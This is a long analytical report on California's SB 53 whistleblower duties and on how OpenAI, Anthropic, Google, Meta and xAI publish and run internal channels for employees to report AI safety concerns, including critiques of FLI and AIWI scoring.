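An employee can disguise her writing style by having an AI system rewrite the report. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) found that guided rewriting made news articles harder to attribute while preserving their meaning. Desai and colleagues found that AI rewriting helped only partly. Rewriting does not change the fact that only five people knew the information in the report, and using the employer's model could leave a copy of the draft in the employer's logs.

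The researcher therefore has to decide how much detail to include, because details that help investigators check her report can also expose her. She can reduce the risk by leaving out meetings and conversations that few people witnessed, and by pointing investigators to records that many employees can open instead of attaching her own copies.

### What the law leaves open

The Act does not define a "reasonable" process. It therefore leaves a large developer free to decide who runs the channel, as long as a court would accept the result as reasonable. Each of the obvious owners has a drawback:

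- **The legal department** knows how to run an investigation, but its lawyers owe their duty to the company. The Institute for Law & AI expects this to deter some people from reporting.
- **A compliance department** may be further from the company's litigation, but its head often answers to executives whom a report might accuse.
- **An outside firm** has more distance from the people involved, but it depends on the company for its fee and cannot fix a dangerous model.

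Ganz and Koch recommend a channel that is independent of the executives and the legal team, preferably under the board's control and with an option to report directly to the board. Gray and Noveroske advise companies to give a single executive responsibility for compliance with the Act. That is sensible for meeting deadlines, but if the same executive controls the channel, employees may hesitate to report anything that reflects badly on that executive. The companies differ in who they put in charge of the channel.

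As the Institute notes, no provision expressly forbids a company from trying to find out who reported. An employee could argue that they can't report "anonymously" through a process the company uses to identify whistleblowers. I expect a court would take this argument seriously, since the legislature asked for a liberal reading of the Act.

An honest investigation can expose the researcher too. To learn why nobody ran the test, investigators have to interview the people who knew about it, and she is one of them.

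The Act also has no confidentiality rules for the channel, which both Luskin and the Institute criticise. Anonymity keeps the reporter's identity from the company, but confidentiality would require anyone who learns it to keep it secret. The researcher would need confidentiality if she gave investigators her name so that they could question her properly, or if they worked out who she was. The Attorney General's hotline does have a confidentiality rule, at least for the initial review. Ganz and Koch want internal channels to be both anonymous and confidential. CEB goes beyond the statute in advising companies to make their channels confidential, have trained staff monitor them and keep detailed logs. Such logs can help identify a reporter if they record when and from where she wrote.

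The Act's $1 million penalty does not cover the whistleblower duties in the Labor Code, so a company does not risk it merely by running a poor channel or none. The penalty could apply if the company promised such a channel in its published framework and then failed to provide it. Either way, any employee may report the failure to the authorities under § 1102.5, because a missing channel violates the Labor Code.

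### A report can qualify for the channel but not for protection

Good faith is enough for an employee to use the channel, but § 1107.1 protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause to believe what she reported. The Institute for Law & AI identifies this mismatch as a flaw in the law.

Suppose a covered employee overhears part of a conversation in the canteen and becomes convinced that the company skipped the biological weapons test. He could easily check the test records, which show that the test took place, but he doesn't. He reports his suspicion through the channel, the company works out who he is, and his manager demotes him. He used the channel properly, because his belief was honest. But a court could find that he had no reasonable grounds for it, and he would have no claim for retaliation under § 1107.1. The researcher in the earlier example is in a much stronger position,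 because she can point to the framework's promise and the missing test results. She would be wise to keep a note of what she knew when she filed, as long as doing so doesn't involve taking confidential documents.

According to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*, Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig argues that a good-faith standard would make protection simpler for employees. The case for the stricter standard, that it discourages careless accusations, is weaker for internal reports, because a mistaken warning takes up some of the company investigators' time but reveals nothing to outsiders.

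The Act may also leave some reports made through the channel unprotected from retaliation. The Institute describes the Act as clearly prohibiting retaliation against people entitled to use the channel, but the paragraph creating the channel contains no such ban. The ban is in § 1107.1(a), which protects reports to a person with authority over the employee or to a covered colleague who can investigate, and does not mention the channel. If an outside firm or an in-house lawyer receives a report of danger, the company could argue that the report went to neither kind of recipient. The employee has a good answer, since the report is meant for the company and must reach its officers within the quarterly cycle, but no court is known to have decided the point.

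The company might also guess wrong and demote one of the other four people who knew about the skipped test. Section 1102.5 would help that person, because the report alleged a violation and the section also covers suspected whistleblowers. If the report had warned of a danger that broke no law, the person would have no clear protection, because § 1107.1 does not cover suspected whistleblowers.

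## What have OpenAI and Anthropic set up?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published whistleblowing policies, which outsiders can compare with SB 53. OpenAI has one policy for all kinds of concerns, with an anonymous line open to everyone who works for the company. Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the voluntary document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. A separate Anthropic policy covers reports of lawbreaking, but no public copy is known.

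### How OpenAI changed its policy

OpenAI's anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, opened in April 2024 and is available 24 hours a day, according to OpenAI (2026). The company published its first whistleblowing policy that October, after a public dispute over its restrictive exit agreements. It published a revised policy on 12 January 2026, eleven days after SB 53 took effect.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) was three pages long and treated AI safety as a matter of misconduct, meaning breaches of law or company policy. If an employee thought a launch was dangerous but it broke no rule, her concern was classed as one about a "business or policy decision" and went to the team responsible for the subject. OpenAI could choose to tell employees who gave their names about the result, but it did not offer this to anonymous reporters.

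OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has 13 pages and makes several improvements:

- Safety concerns that involve no violation have their own category and review process.
- The Compliance team, instead of Legal, answers questions about the policy and oversees reports.
- OpenAI sets target dates for acknowledging some reports and updating the people who made them.
- Staff learn that they may report to Congress or the California Attorney General without telling OpenAI first. The policy mentions SB 53 by name and links to the Attorney General's whistleblower page.
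- OpenAI forbids retaliation against people who refuse to take part in misconduct. Its definition of retaliation includes subtle forms, such as repeatedly isolating someone.

OpenAI's 2026 policy also no longer includes a useful 2024 rule that forbade personnel from trying to find out who had used the Integrity Line anonymously, though OpenAI may still have the ban in another internal document. OpenAI now says that it cannot access metadata that would identify the reporter, and that it will respect requests for anonymity. Neither measure stops a manager from guessing the author from the report's contents.

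The other lost promise protected people whose good-faith concerns turned out to be unsubstantiated. OpenAI now defines good faith as a "reasonable belief" and calls a report bad faith if the employee knows it is false or misleading. An employee with an honest but unreasonable belief fits neither definition. Under SB 53, an honest belief is enough for a covered employee to use the channel.

### What OpenAI staff can report

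OpenAI's policy applies to employees, interns, agents, contractors and anyone else providing services to the company. This is broader than SB 53 requires, since the law mandates a channel only for covered employees. But OpenAI asks outside workers to go to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency.

*Misconduct* includes breaches of law, regulation or OpenAI policy, as well as workplace health and safety risks. An *AI safety concern* is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. This category has no casualty threshold or list of qualifying model behaviours. An employee could use it to report that a chatbot gives fatally wrong medical advice, which § 1107.1 would probably not cover.

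OpenAI staff can report misconduct to a manager, Compliance, human resources, Legal, the security investigations team or the Integrity Line, which accepts written and spoken reports. OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary work discussions first, because these questions often need a lot of context, but staff may take a safety concern to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time.

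One passage in OpenAI's policy could discourage reports. OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If they did, according to the policy, disagreement alone "does not mean something has gone wrong". This is sensible advice for most disputes, but a well-meant and carefully debated decision can still be dangerous. SB 53 protects a covered employee's warning about such a decision if the warning meets the Act's other conditions.

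### One report, two possible procedures

Consider again the safety researcher who learned that her company had released a model without a promised biological weapons test. Suppose she works for OpenAI and files through the Integrity Line on Tuesday 12 May 2026. If the company treats her report as misconduct, the policy sets out the following procedure:

1. **Acknowledgement:** OpenAI aims to confirm receipt within two business days, so by 14 May.
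2. **Assignment:** After checking for conflicts of interest, it gives the report to an investigation team, typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security. It may also notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious.
3. **Investigation:** The investigator gathers documents, interviews those involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke the law or a company policy.
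4. **Decision:** The investigator discusses the findings with departments such as human resources, then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline.
5. **Update and closure:** OpenAI promises an update within 30 days, so by 11 June, unless there are extenuating circumstances. It also tells her when it has resolved the issue.

For some reports, including those about retaliation, OpenAI may contact the employee again 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation. The 30-day update would arrive by 12 June, when SB 53's first monthly update is due. OpenAI doesn't promise a second update if the investigation is still open on 12 July.

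OpenAI follows a different procedure if it treats the same report as an AI safety concern. Compliance and subject experts review whether the right people made the decision with enough information. Unless Compliance concludes that they did, it may take the matter to senior leadership, the board's Safety and Security Committee, or the Safety Advisory Group, which assesses the safety of proposed releases. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. It sets no deadlines for acknowledging the report or providing updates, and promises only to follow up and tell the researcher when the review has ended.

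Handling safety concerns this way is defensible, because experts often disagree about risk and an investigator trained to find misconduct may have little to add. The review could also help when a warning never reached the people who approved a release. But because it covers only who made the decision and what they knew, Compliance could close the case even if the decision was wrong. OpenAI also owes the researcher monthly updates when the concern involves a catastrophic risk, and its published safety procedure does not provide for them.

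The policy doesn't make entirely clear which procedure applies to the skipped test. OpenAI lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", its voluntary safety policy, as an example of a safety concern, but it counts violations of law and intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct. In a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under SB 53, OpenAI commits to evaluating covered models before deployment, so a skipped test could break the law as well as company policy. Citing this framework in her report would help the researcher, because it would make it harder to treat the matter as a disagreement about safety.

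### What if the report accuses someone senior?

OpenAI's conflict check should keep an accused investigator off the case, but the policy doesn't identify who takes over if the accused person runs Compliance or is a senior executive. The policy also gives staff no direct route to the board. They can report to Compliance, which decides whether to involve a board committee.

The decision step raises a similar problem. If the researcher believes that a senior executive ordered the release without the test, the "appropriate manager" who helps decide the outcome might work for that executive. A sensible investigator would choose somebody else, but OpenAI's written rules do not expressly require it.

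### AIWI's assessment of OpenAI

AIWI had already assessed OpenAI's 2024 policy, with help from outside specialists in whistleblowing and employment law, and had given the company 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that the new policy significantly or partially addressed eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. AIWI called it the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy from any frontier AI company. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when it received AIWI's findings, so AIWI's advice may not have prompted the changes.

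AIWI based its recommendations on Transparency International's principles, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, and its own concerns about AI companies, so the score of eight out of 13 does not measure compliance with SB 53. AIWI also called the assessment preliminary.

The three critical improvements were a larger role for Compliance, a separate category for safety concerns and new time limits. AIWI gives a little too much credit for the time limits, because the two-day acknowledgement and the 30-day update appear only in the procedure for misconduct. An employee who warns of a danger that breaks no law has no written assurance of either.

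AIWI found several remaining gaps in the policy's text, though it noted that OpenAI may fill them in practice. The policy gives no information about appeals or about how OpenAI monitors whether the system works. The promise to get a reporter's consent before sharing their identity appears only in the appendix for EU countries. Employees there therefore have a clearer promise of confidentiality than those in California, who are told only that OpenAI shares information with people who need to know.

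OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may also be hard to enforce. AIWI notes that an internal policy does not normally create legal rights unless the employer says so, and that American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at will. This matters most for self-employed contractors, who have no protection under SB 53 and may have only OpenAI's promise to rely on.

AIWI also listed four SB 53 requirements that it could not find in the policy. It was right about two of them: continuing monthly updates, and quarterly reports to officers and directors. The other two need correction:

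- **Notice of rights:** AIWI looked for an annual notice that the company must also display at all times. The Act requires only one of the two, and OpenAI could do either without mentioning it in this policy.
- **Accusations against leaders:** AIWI looked for a separate procedure for misconduct by senior leaders. The Act doesn't require one. It only excuses the company from sharing a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses.

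AIWI also suggested that OpenAI regards all its employees as covered employees, because anyone can use the anonymous line. I doubt this follows, because the line is also open to contractors, who are not employees and so cannot be covered employees. OpenAI may have decided to open its channel to more people than the law requires.

### Do reports still go through the lawyers?

In December 2025, *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, objected that OpenAI's whistleblower channels ran through its legal team, which would have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute. The objection concerned OpenAI's 2024 policy, which gave the legal team's address for both reports and questions.

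The 2026 policy only partly answers the objection. Compliance now manages the Integrity Line and oversees the review process, but staff can still report to Legal, and the Security Legal team may lead an investigation. OpenAI lists a Chief Compliance Officer and a General Counsel as separate positions in its Frontier Governance Framework, but it doesn't disclose whether one reports to the other. AIWI also found it unclear how independent Compliance is from Legal, human resources and the executives.

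Involving the lawyers could harm a reporter even if they behave honestly. Their duty is to the company, and the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group that AIWI quotes, warns that they have no obligation to pass a complaint to the government. The company might also claim attorney-client privilege, the right to keep legal advice secret, over discussions of the report. If OpenAI later demoted the researcher, she might need those discussions to show why. AIWI found no promise in the policy that the company wouldn't claim privilege.

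The National Whistleblower Center advises insiders to be very cautious about internal channels in general. In support, AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. In 2021, 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally. Of the retaliation cases the SEC documented, 95% involved people who had first reported internally.

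The SEC's two figures describe different groups of people, so combining them can only illustrate how much more retaliation internal reporters might face than other whistleblowers. If 75 of 100 whistleblowers reported internally first, and 19 of the 20 who suffered retaliation were among those 75, the rate of retaliation would be about 25% for internal reporters and 4% for the rest, a sixfold difference. Some difference is inevitable, because a company cannot retaliate over a report it doesn't know about. The figures also do not show how often companies retaliate against people who report anonymously, and anonymous reporting is what SB 53 tries to encourage.

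### Anthropic's policy for breaches of its own rules

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked the companies whether they had published their whistleblowing policies. Anthropic answered that it had a non-public policy and expected to "share more publicly in the near future" (Future of Life Institute, *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic*, 2025).

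Anthropic published its RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy that December. It released a revised version to staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March. AIWI praised Anthropic as the first AI developer to publish such a policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish the policy, although the law was about to take effect and AIWI had been campaigning for publication since July.

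The reporting policy covers suspected breaches of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP). Version 3.4 of the RSP, dated 8 July 2026, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Anthropic may remove sensitive passages from the public version but must disclose that it has done so. For example, an employee who had read the full report and noticed that Anthropic had removed a passage without disclosing it could report a breach.

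The number of employees who can make this comparison may have fallen. Before version 3.4, Anthropic had to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Now it has to share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributes the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some information. The change is understandable, but if fewer employees see the unredacted reports, fewer can notice a problem, and anyone who reports one is easier to identify.

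Breaches of some parts of the RSP would also be hard to prove. Anthropic says that it will "strive to avoid" making its safety goals less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them. An employee who saw the company lower a goal for this reason would still have to show that it had not tried hard enough to avoid it. A missing Risk Report would be much easier to prove.

### How a report reaches Anthropic

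According to AIWI, Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and Board members, but the policy also seems to let research partners and outside evaluation organisations use the channel. AIWI said it would ask Anthropic which outsiders the policy covers.

Staff can report by name or anonymously. For anonymous reports, Anthropic uses a hotline run by NAVEX, an outside compliance company, and says it cannot identify the people who use the hotline. Anthropic should therefore be unable to trace a report through the hotline's technical records, but the report's contents could still identify its author.

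Under the policy, an informal conversation does not count as a report, so an employee who mentions a suspected breach to her manager over lunch may not have started the formal procedure. The rule makes it clearer when the company must open a case, but some informal concerns may never appear in its records. OpenAI, by contrast, lists managers as a route for reporting misconduct and expects them to pass concerns on promptly.

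Anthropic's rule cannot remove legal protection, so a warning to a manager can still qualify for protection under § 1107.1 or § 1102.5 even if Anthropic doesn't treat the conversation as a report.

The policy provides for testing the hotline. AIWI welcomed Anthropic's commitment to check compliance through monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI considered Anthropic the first frontier developer to make such a commitment publicly, though it had no details of what the company would measure. Under the RSP, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its main procedural commitments about once a year. That review could cover the reporting process, but the RSP doesn't specify that it will.

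### Who investigates at Anthropic?

By default, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the RSP. Jared Kaplan held this role in December 2025. According to AIWI, the policy sent reports about the RSO's behaviour to Anthropic's President.

Version 3.4 of the RSP gives people making reports more choice by requiring more than one possible recipient, including the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the Board. These commitments probably date from Anthropic's complete rewrite of the RSP in February 2026, since its summaries of later versions mention no change to them.

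The extra choices matter because the RSO's roles could conflict. He approves decisions to develop or release models, gives final approval to Risk Reports together with the chief executive, and decides how to interpret the RSP. If the researcher reported that Anthropic had released a model without a required test, the RSO might have to investigate a release he had approved, under rules he interprets.

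She could avoid this by choosing the other executive. The rule about the Board member would help if she accused the RSO of ordering the release. The rule would less clearly apply if she reported only the missing test, even though the RSO had approved the release. The RSP also doesn't require the Board member to come from outside management, so an executive with a seat on the Board could fill the role.

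Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, correct any problem it confirms, and document each report and its findings. It gives the Board quarterly updates on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the Board promptly and may tell the public.

Anthropic's commitment to notify its Board is firmer than OpenAI's, because OpenAI says only that it may notify a board committee. But Anthropic does not specify in the RSP how many days an investigation may take. It also does not promise monthly updates to the person who reported, either in the RSP or in the February 2026 version of its noncompliance policy. A researcher who filed a report would therefore have no published date by which Anthropic had to tell her anything.

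### Where does Anthropic meet its SB 53 duties?

Anthropic's framework under SB 53 is its Frontier Compliance Framework, which overlaps with the RSP but is separate from it. An employee might find a breach of the compliance framework that does not breach the RSP. That would be a violation of SB 53 for her to report, but Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy would not cover it.

Anthropic may meet its channel duties through a separate Safety and Compliance policy, which covers breaches of law. In December 2025, AIWI described the company's policies for other violations as "not-yet-public". Without the text of those policies, outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic promises an anonymous channel for violations of SB 53, monthly updates on them, or quarterly reports to its officers and directors.

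A similar problem affects warnings about dangers that break no rule. On its transparency website, updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic describes three channels for employees with safety concerns:

- an emergency response system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services;
- a general forum for suggesting safety improvements;
- an anonymous channel "specifically for reporting potential violations" of its RSP commitments.

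Under SB 53, a covered employee at Anthropic who believes that a model could help someone cause an epidemic is entitled to report this anonymously within the company, even if Anthropic has followed every step of its RSP. Anthropic describes its anonymous channel as one for reporting RSP violations, and it doesn't describe its other two channels as anonymous. It may still accept such reports through NAVEX or provide for them in its unpublished policy, but its public documents don't make this clear.

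The law may also not protect people who report only a breach of the RSP. AIWI noted that Anthropic treats these internal reports as legally protected from retaliation, and asked for the legal basis. Breaking a voluntary policy is not in itself illegal, so unless the report also meets the conditions of § 1102.5 or § 1107.1, the employee might have to depend on Anthropic's own promise.

OpenAI's SB 53 framework fills few of the gaps in the company's whistleblowing policy. It mentions "employee escalation" only as one way the company might detect a safety incident, and describes no anonymous channel. Because the channel is not in the framework, the Act's $1 million penalty does not apply to it. Anthropic's summary of its Frontier Compliance Framework lists risk assessment, mitigations, security and incident response, but no reporting channel, though the summary is short and may have left one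 out.

### The published wording, duty by duty

The table compares SB 53's requirements with OpenAI's January 2026 policy and Anthropic's public descriptions of its reporting system. "Not found" means these documents contain no such commitment. Either company may still comply, because SB 53 does not require it to publish its internal procedures.

| Duty under SB 53 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
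| Let covered employees report violations of SB 53 anonymously | **Stated.** All personnel can report breaches of law through the Integrity Line | **Partly stated.** The anonymous channel covers breaches of the RSP, which may also violate SB 53 |
| Let covered employees report catastrophic dangers anonymously, even without a violation | **Stated.** Safety concerns need not involve a violation | **Partly stated.** The anonymous channel covers dangers that involve a breach of the RSP |
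| Update the reporter every month on the investigation and the company's response | **Partly stated.** One update within 30 days for misconduct; no schedule for safety concerns | **Not found** |
| Share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter | **Not found.** OpenAI may notify board committees about some reports | **Partly stated.** The Board receives quarterly updates on RSP reports; the RSP has no matching promise for all officers |
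| Give covered employees notice of their rights, by display or yearly message | **Partly stated.** The policy mentions SB 53 and the Attorney General's hotline, but no display or yearly notice | **Not found** in the RSP or on the transparency website |
| Do not retaliate against protected reporters | **Stated.** Covers all personnel who report in good faith | **Partly stated.** The RSP protects people who report breaches of it |

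## What do Google, Meta and xAI offer, and how do outsiders rate the channels?

Google, Meta and xAI have not published full whistleblowing policies, so outsiders have to rely on the companies' codes of conduct, safety frameworks and answers to a questionnaire for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which scores whistleblowing policies among other safety practices.

It is also unclear whether SB 53 requires Google, Meta and xAI to run an anonymous channel. CalMatters (2025) described the law as protecting employees at "companies like Google and OpenAI", but in January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. If any of the three doesn't promise an anonymous channel in its documents, that is therefore weak evidence of a violation.

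### Google

In 2025 Google told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that it had a public whistleblowing policy, and pointed to its code of conduct, but FLI recorded that Google had no public policy. According to FLI, the code tells staff where they can take concerns and forbids retaliation. It covers employees and the "extended workforce", Google's name for contractors and agency staff. Google said several internal policies also deal with whistleblowing, but it has not published them.

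According to its survey answers, Google lets staff report breaches of the law or of its safety framework, pressure to suppress concerns, and misleading statements about AI capabilities. Staff can also report credible safety concerns even when no rule has been broken. Google allows anonymous reports and says it has technical measures to protect the reporter's identity. Its investigators can examine senior management and hire outside experts without asking for approval.

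One of Google's answers appears to go further than SB 53. Google said its policy broadly protects people who turn to outsiders when internal channels fail, and the question listed accredited journalists as an example. However, OpenAI gave the same answer and added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. Google's answer may have a similar limit, so an employee who contacted a reporter relying on it would be taking a risk.

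When FLI repeated the survey in 2026, Google answered "No changes since last year" and skipped the whistleblowing questions. SB 53 took effect between the two surveys. If Google is a large frontier developer, it now has to provide the Act's monthly updates and quarterly reports. Google may already have been doing both, or it may have changed its internal procedures without telling FLI.

### Meta

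Meta has a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that its staff can read but the public cannot. Meta summarises the policy in its code of conduct and runs an integrity line with a public web page.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, adds that Meta "is developing further protocols" for reporting non-compliance with the framework and any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety arising from ...". The wording about danger closely follows § 1107.1. FLI still described the protocols as under development in evidence it collected up to 3 June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect. No later version of the framework is known, so it is unclear whether Meta has finished the protocols.

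Like SB 53, Meta's planned protocols would let employees report anonymously and receive updates on the report's status and any steps taken in response. But Meta promises "regular" updates, whereas the Act requires monthly ones. Meta's promise not to retaliate mentions employees who report non-compliance in good faith or refuse to do something unlawful. It doesn't mention employees who report a danger that breaks no rule, although the protocols would accept their reports.

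All reports would ultimately go to Meta's internal governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. The last two also decide whether to approve models for deployment. If the safety researcher from the earlier examples worked at Meta and reported that it had released a model without a promised test, her report would reach the people who approve releases. SB 53 lets a company exclude an accused officer when it shares reports each quarter, but Meta describes no such exception.

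None of this shows that Meta has broken the law. Even if it is a large frontier developer, its integrity line may have served as the internal channel since January. In the 2026 survey, Meta said its policy already covers credible safety concerns, including the possible loss of control of a model, even when no specific rule has been broken. The new protocols may only add special handling for reports that staff could already make. Meta's employees can check the internal policy to see whether this is so.

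### xAI

On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) updated its safety framework and stated that it complies with the Act. The company says employees can "anonymously report concerns about nonadherence" to the framework and are protected from retaliation. This promise doesn't clearly cover dangers that could arise even if xAI follows the framework. In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) lists "employee escalation" among the ways it might learn of a critical incident.

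xAI last answered FLI's survey in 2025. It told FLI that it had a non-public policy covering violations of law, and it ticked none of the other four kinds of concern. It allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity. It also said that it protects employees who go to a competent regulator. The December framework is newer than these answers, so xAI may have widened the policy since.

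xAI's legal position has probably changed too. In January its revenue seemed too low for it to count as a large developer. On 2 February 2026, SpaceX confirmed that it had acquired xAI, as FLI notes. SpaceX earns billions of dollars a year, and the Act counts affiliates' revenue. xAI could argue that SpaceX's 2025 revenue doesn't count because the acquisition came later, but that argument won't help from 1 January 2027, when the test will use 2026 revenue. xAI has also already published a framework under the Act, which only large developers must do.

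### Microsoft and Amazon

Less is known about Microsoft and Amazon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists both among twelve companies with published safety policies, but publishing a policy does not show that a company has an anonymous channel that meets SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI did not include either company in its January count of publicly known frontier developers, so the Act may not apply to them.

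FLI doesn't grade either company, but it cites Microsoft as an example of openness about whistleblowing and says that such companies publish annual statistics on it.

### How FLI scores a policy

FLI rates each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 items, from 0 to 10, in five groups:

- **Reporting channels (8 items):** who can report, what they can report, and to whom.
- **Protections (7 items):** confidentiality and safeguards against retaliation.
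- **Investigation (5 items):** deadlines, appeals, and the independence of investigators.
- **Running the system (5 items):** staff training, record-keeping, outside audits and statistics.
- **AI safety (4 items):** for example, protection for people who report breaches of a company's safety framework.

FLI based most of the items on an international standard for whistleblowing systems (ISO 37002), guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, and the EU's Whistleblowing Directive. It scores companies on their public documents and survey answers, and gives 0 where it finds no information.

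The overall score appears to be the average of the five group averages, because averaging them reproduces the published figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Each AI safety item would therefore make up 5% of the total, twice as much as an item on reporting channels. The table shows the July 2026 scores, with FLI's November 2025 scores in brackets.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
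|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall average** | 5.7 (4.7) | 5.6 (4.9) | 5.4 (4.8) | 4.7 (2.2) | 1.0 (1.0) |
| Anonymous two-way messages | 10 (10) | 0 (10) | 0 (10) | 0 (10) | 0 (5) |
| Acknowledgement within seven days | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 10 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Feedback within three months | 0 (0) | 2 (2) | 10 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Monitoring for retaliation for at least 12 months afterwards | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
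| Statistics on how well the system works | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

Two-way messaging matters most for SB 53, because the monthly updates to anonymous employees depend on it. FLI cut the scores of Google, OpenAI and Meta on this item from 10 to 0. FLI probably applied a stricter test, since all three companies are unlikely to have shut down a working system within eight months, and Google reported no changes. In its survey, FLI asks whether a company accepts anonymous reports and protects the reporter's identity, but not whether investigators can write back. A company with a two-way system might therefore not have mentioned it.

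OpenAI earned its two scores of 10 for deadlines after it revised its policy in January 2026. These scores are too high for the reports SB 53 is mainly about, because OpenAI's deadlines apply to reports of misconduct and not to safety concerns.

A company that does some of what FLI asks for can also score 0. OpenAI, for example, may check on some reporters a few weeks after closing an investigation, which is well short of FLI's 12 months. The longer period is sensible because an employee's next performance review or promotion decision may be many months away.

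Meta's average more than doubled, but its answers appear in the 2026 survey and not the 2025 one, so some of the increase probably comes from Meta telling FLI more about a system it already had.

### How reliable are the scores?

Google reported no changes between the two editions, yet its average rose from 4.9 to 5.6. FLI changed Google's scores on 11 of the 29 items, including confidentiality, which went from 2 to 8, and protection for the people who handle reports, which went from 0 to 8. It seems more likely that FLI read the same evidence differently than that Google revised its code of conduct between editions. If so, grading alone can move a company's average by 0.7, which is more than the 0.3 gap between Anthropic in first place and OpenAI in third.

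The top of the ranking also seems to contain an arithmetic error. FLI gives Google 10 on each of the four AI safety items but 9 for the group as a whole. With a group score of 10, Google's average would be about 5.8, ahead of Anthropic's.

A bigger problem is that a company can score as highly for a survey answer as for a published rule. On protection for reporting deception of regulators, evaluators or the public, Anthropic, Google and Meta each score 10 and OpenAI scores 2. Most of the difference is probably because Anthropic, Google and Meta ticked a box in their most recent survey answers saying that their policies cover misleading communications about AI capabilities, and OpenAI left it blank. Outsiders can read OpenAI's policy and find its weaknesses, but they can't check what Google and Meta say about their internal policies.

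Meta also scores 10 for explicitly protecting people who report breaches of its safety framework, although it was still developing the protocol for those reports. FLI cites Meta's survey answers and harassment policy as evidence for the scores. Meta forbids retaliation in an older copy of that policy, but only against people who oppose harassment or discrimination or take part in a complaint. That would not help a researcher who warned that a model could assist in making a pathogen, so the score must rest mostly on the survey answers.

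xAI, on the other hand, scores 0 on the same item, even though its December 2025 framework promises anonymity and protection from retaliation to employees who report breaches of it. FLI cites only the 2025 survey as evidence for xAI's scores, so it appears to have overlooked this passage. A score of 5 or 6 might have been fair for a promise of one sentence. OpenAI's score for protecting reports to outside regulators and AI safety bodies fell from 10 to 0, after it had published a policy that names the California Attorney General as somewhere staff can go.

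The scores still show large differences between companies, but the order of the top three means very little. xAI has disclosed much less than the other four companies, and correcting a few items would not change that. The lack of published statistics is also a robust finding, because misreading a policy could not hide figures that a company had released.

### AIWI's campaign for publication

AIWI takes a simpler approach and rates only how much companies disclose. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call that it leads with academics and other non-profits, urges developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. It defines three levels:

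- **Level 0:** the company discloses that a policy exists, perhaps with a hotline address and a general promise not to retaliate.
- **Level 1:** the policy itself is public, including who is protected, how investigations work and what rights staff have to report outside the company.
- **Level 2:** the company also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and the share of whistleblowers who later left.

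In AIWI's table, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and the French developer Mistral all reach Level 0, only OpenAI reaches Level 1, and none reaches Level 2. FLI also treats Anthropic's policy as public. AIWI may not have updated its table since Anthropic published the policy, or it may want to see the company's other policies too, as it called the published one "partial".

The case for Level 1 is strong. A whistleblowing policy describes procedures, so publishing it reveals no trade secrets. Companies such as the chip-equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken already publish theirs. Publication also lets employees read the rules without their managers finding out. One former insider told AIWI that the company would automatically inform managers when someone took its training on internal whistleblowing.

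Level 2 would reveal more, but the figures would be hard to interpret, because a company that receives no reports may have no problems or may have employees who are too frightened to speak. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and fewer major lawsuits. This is only a correlation, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid fines. Still, it suggests that a high number of reports shouldn't embarrass a company.

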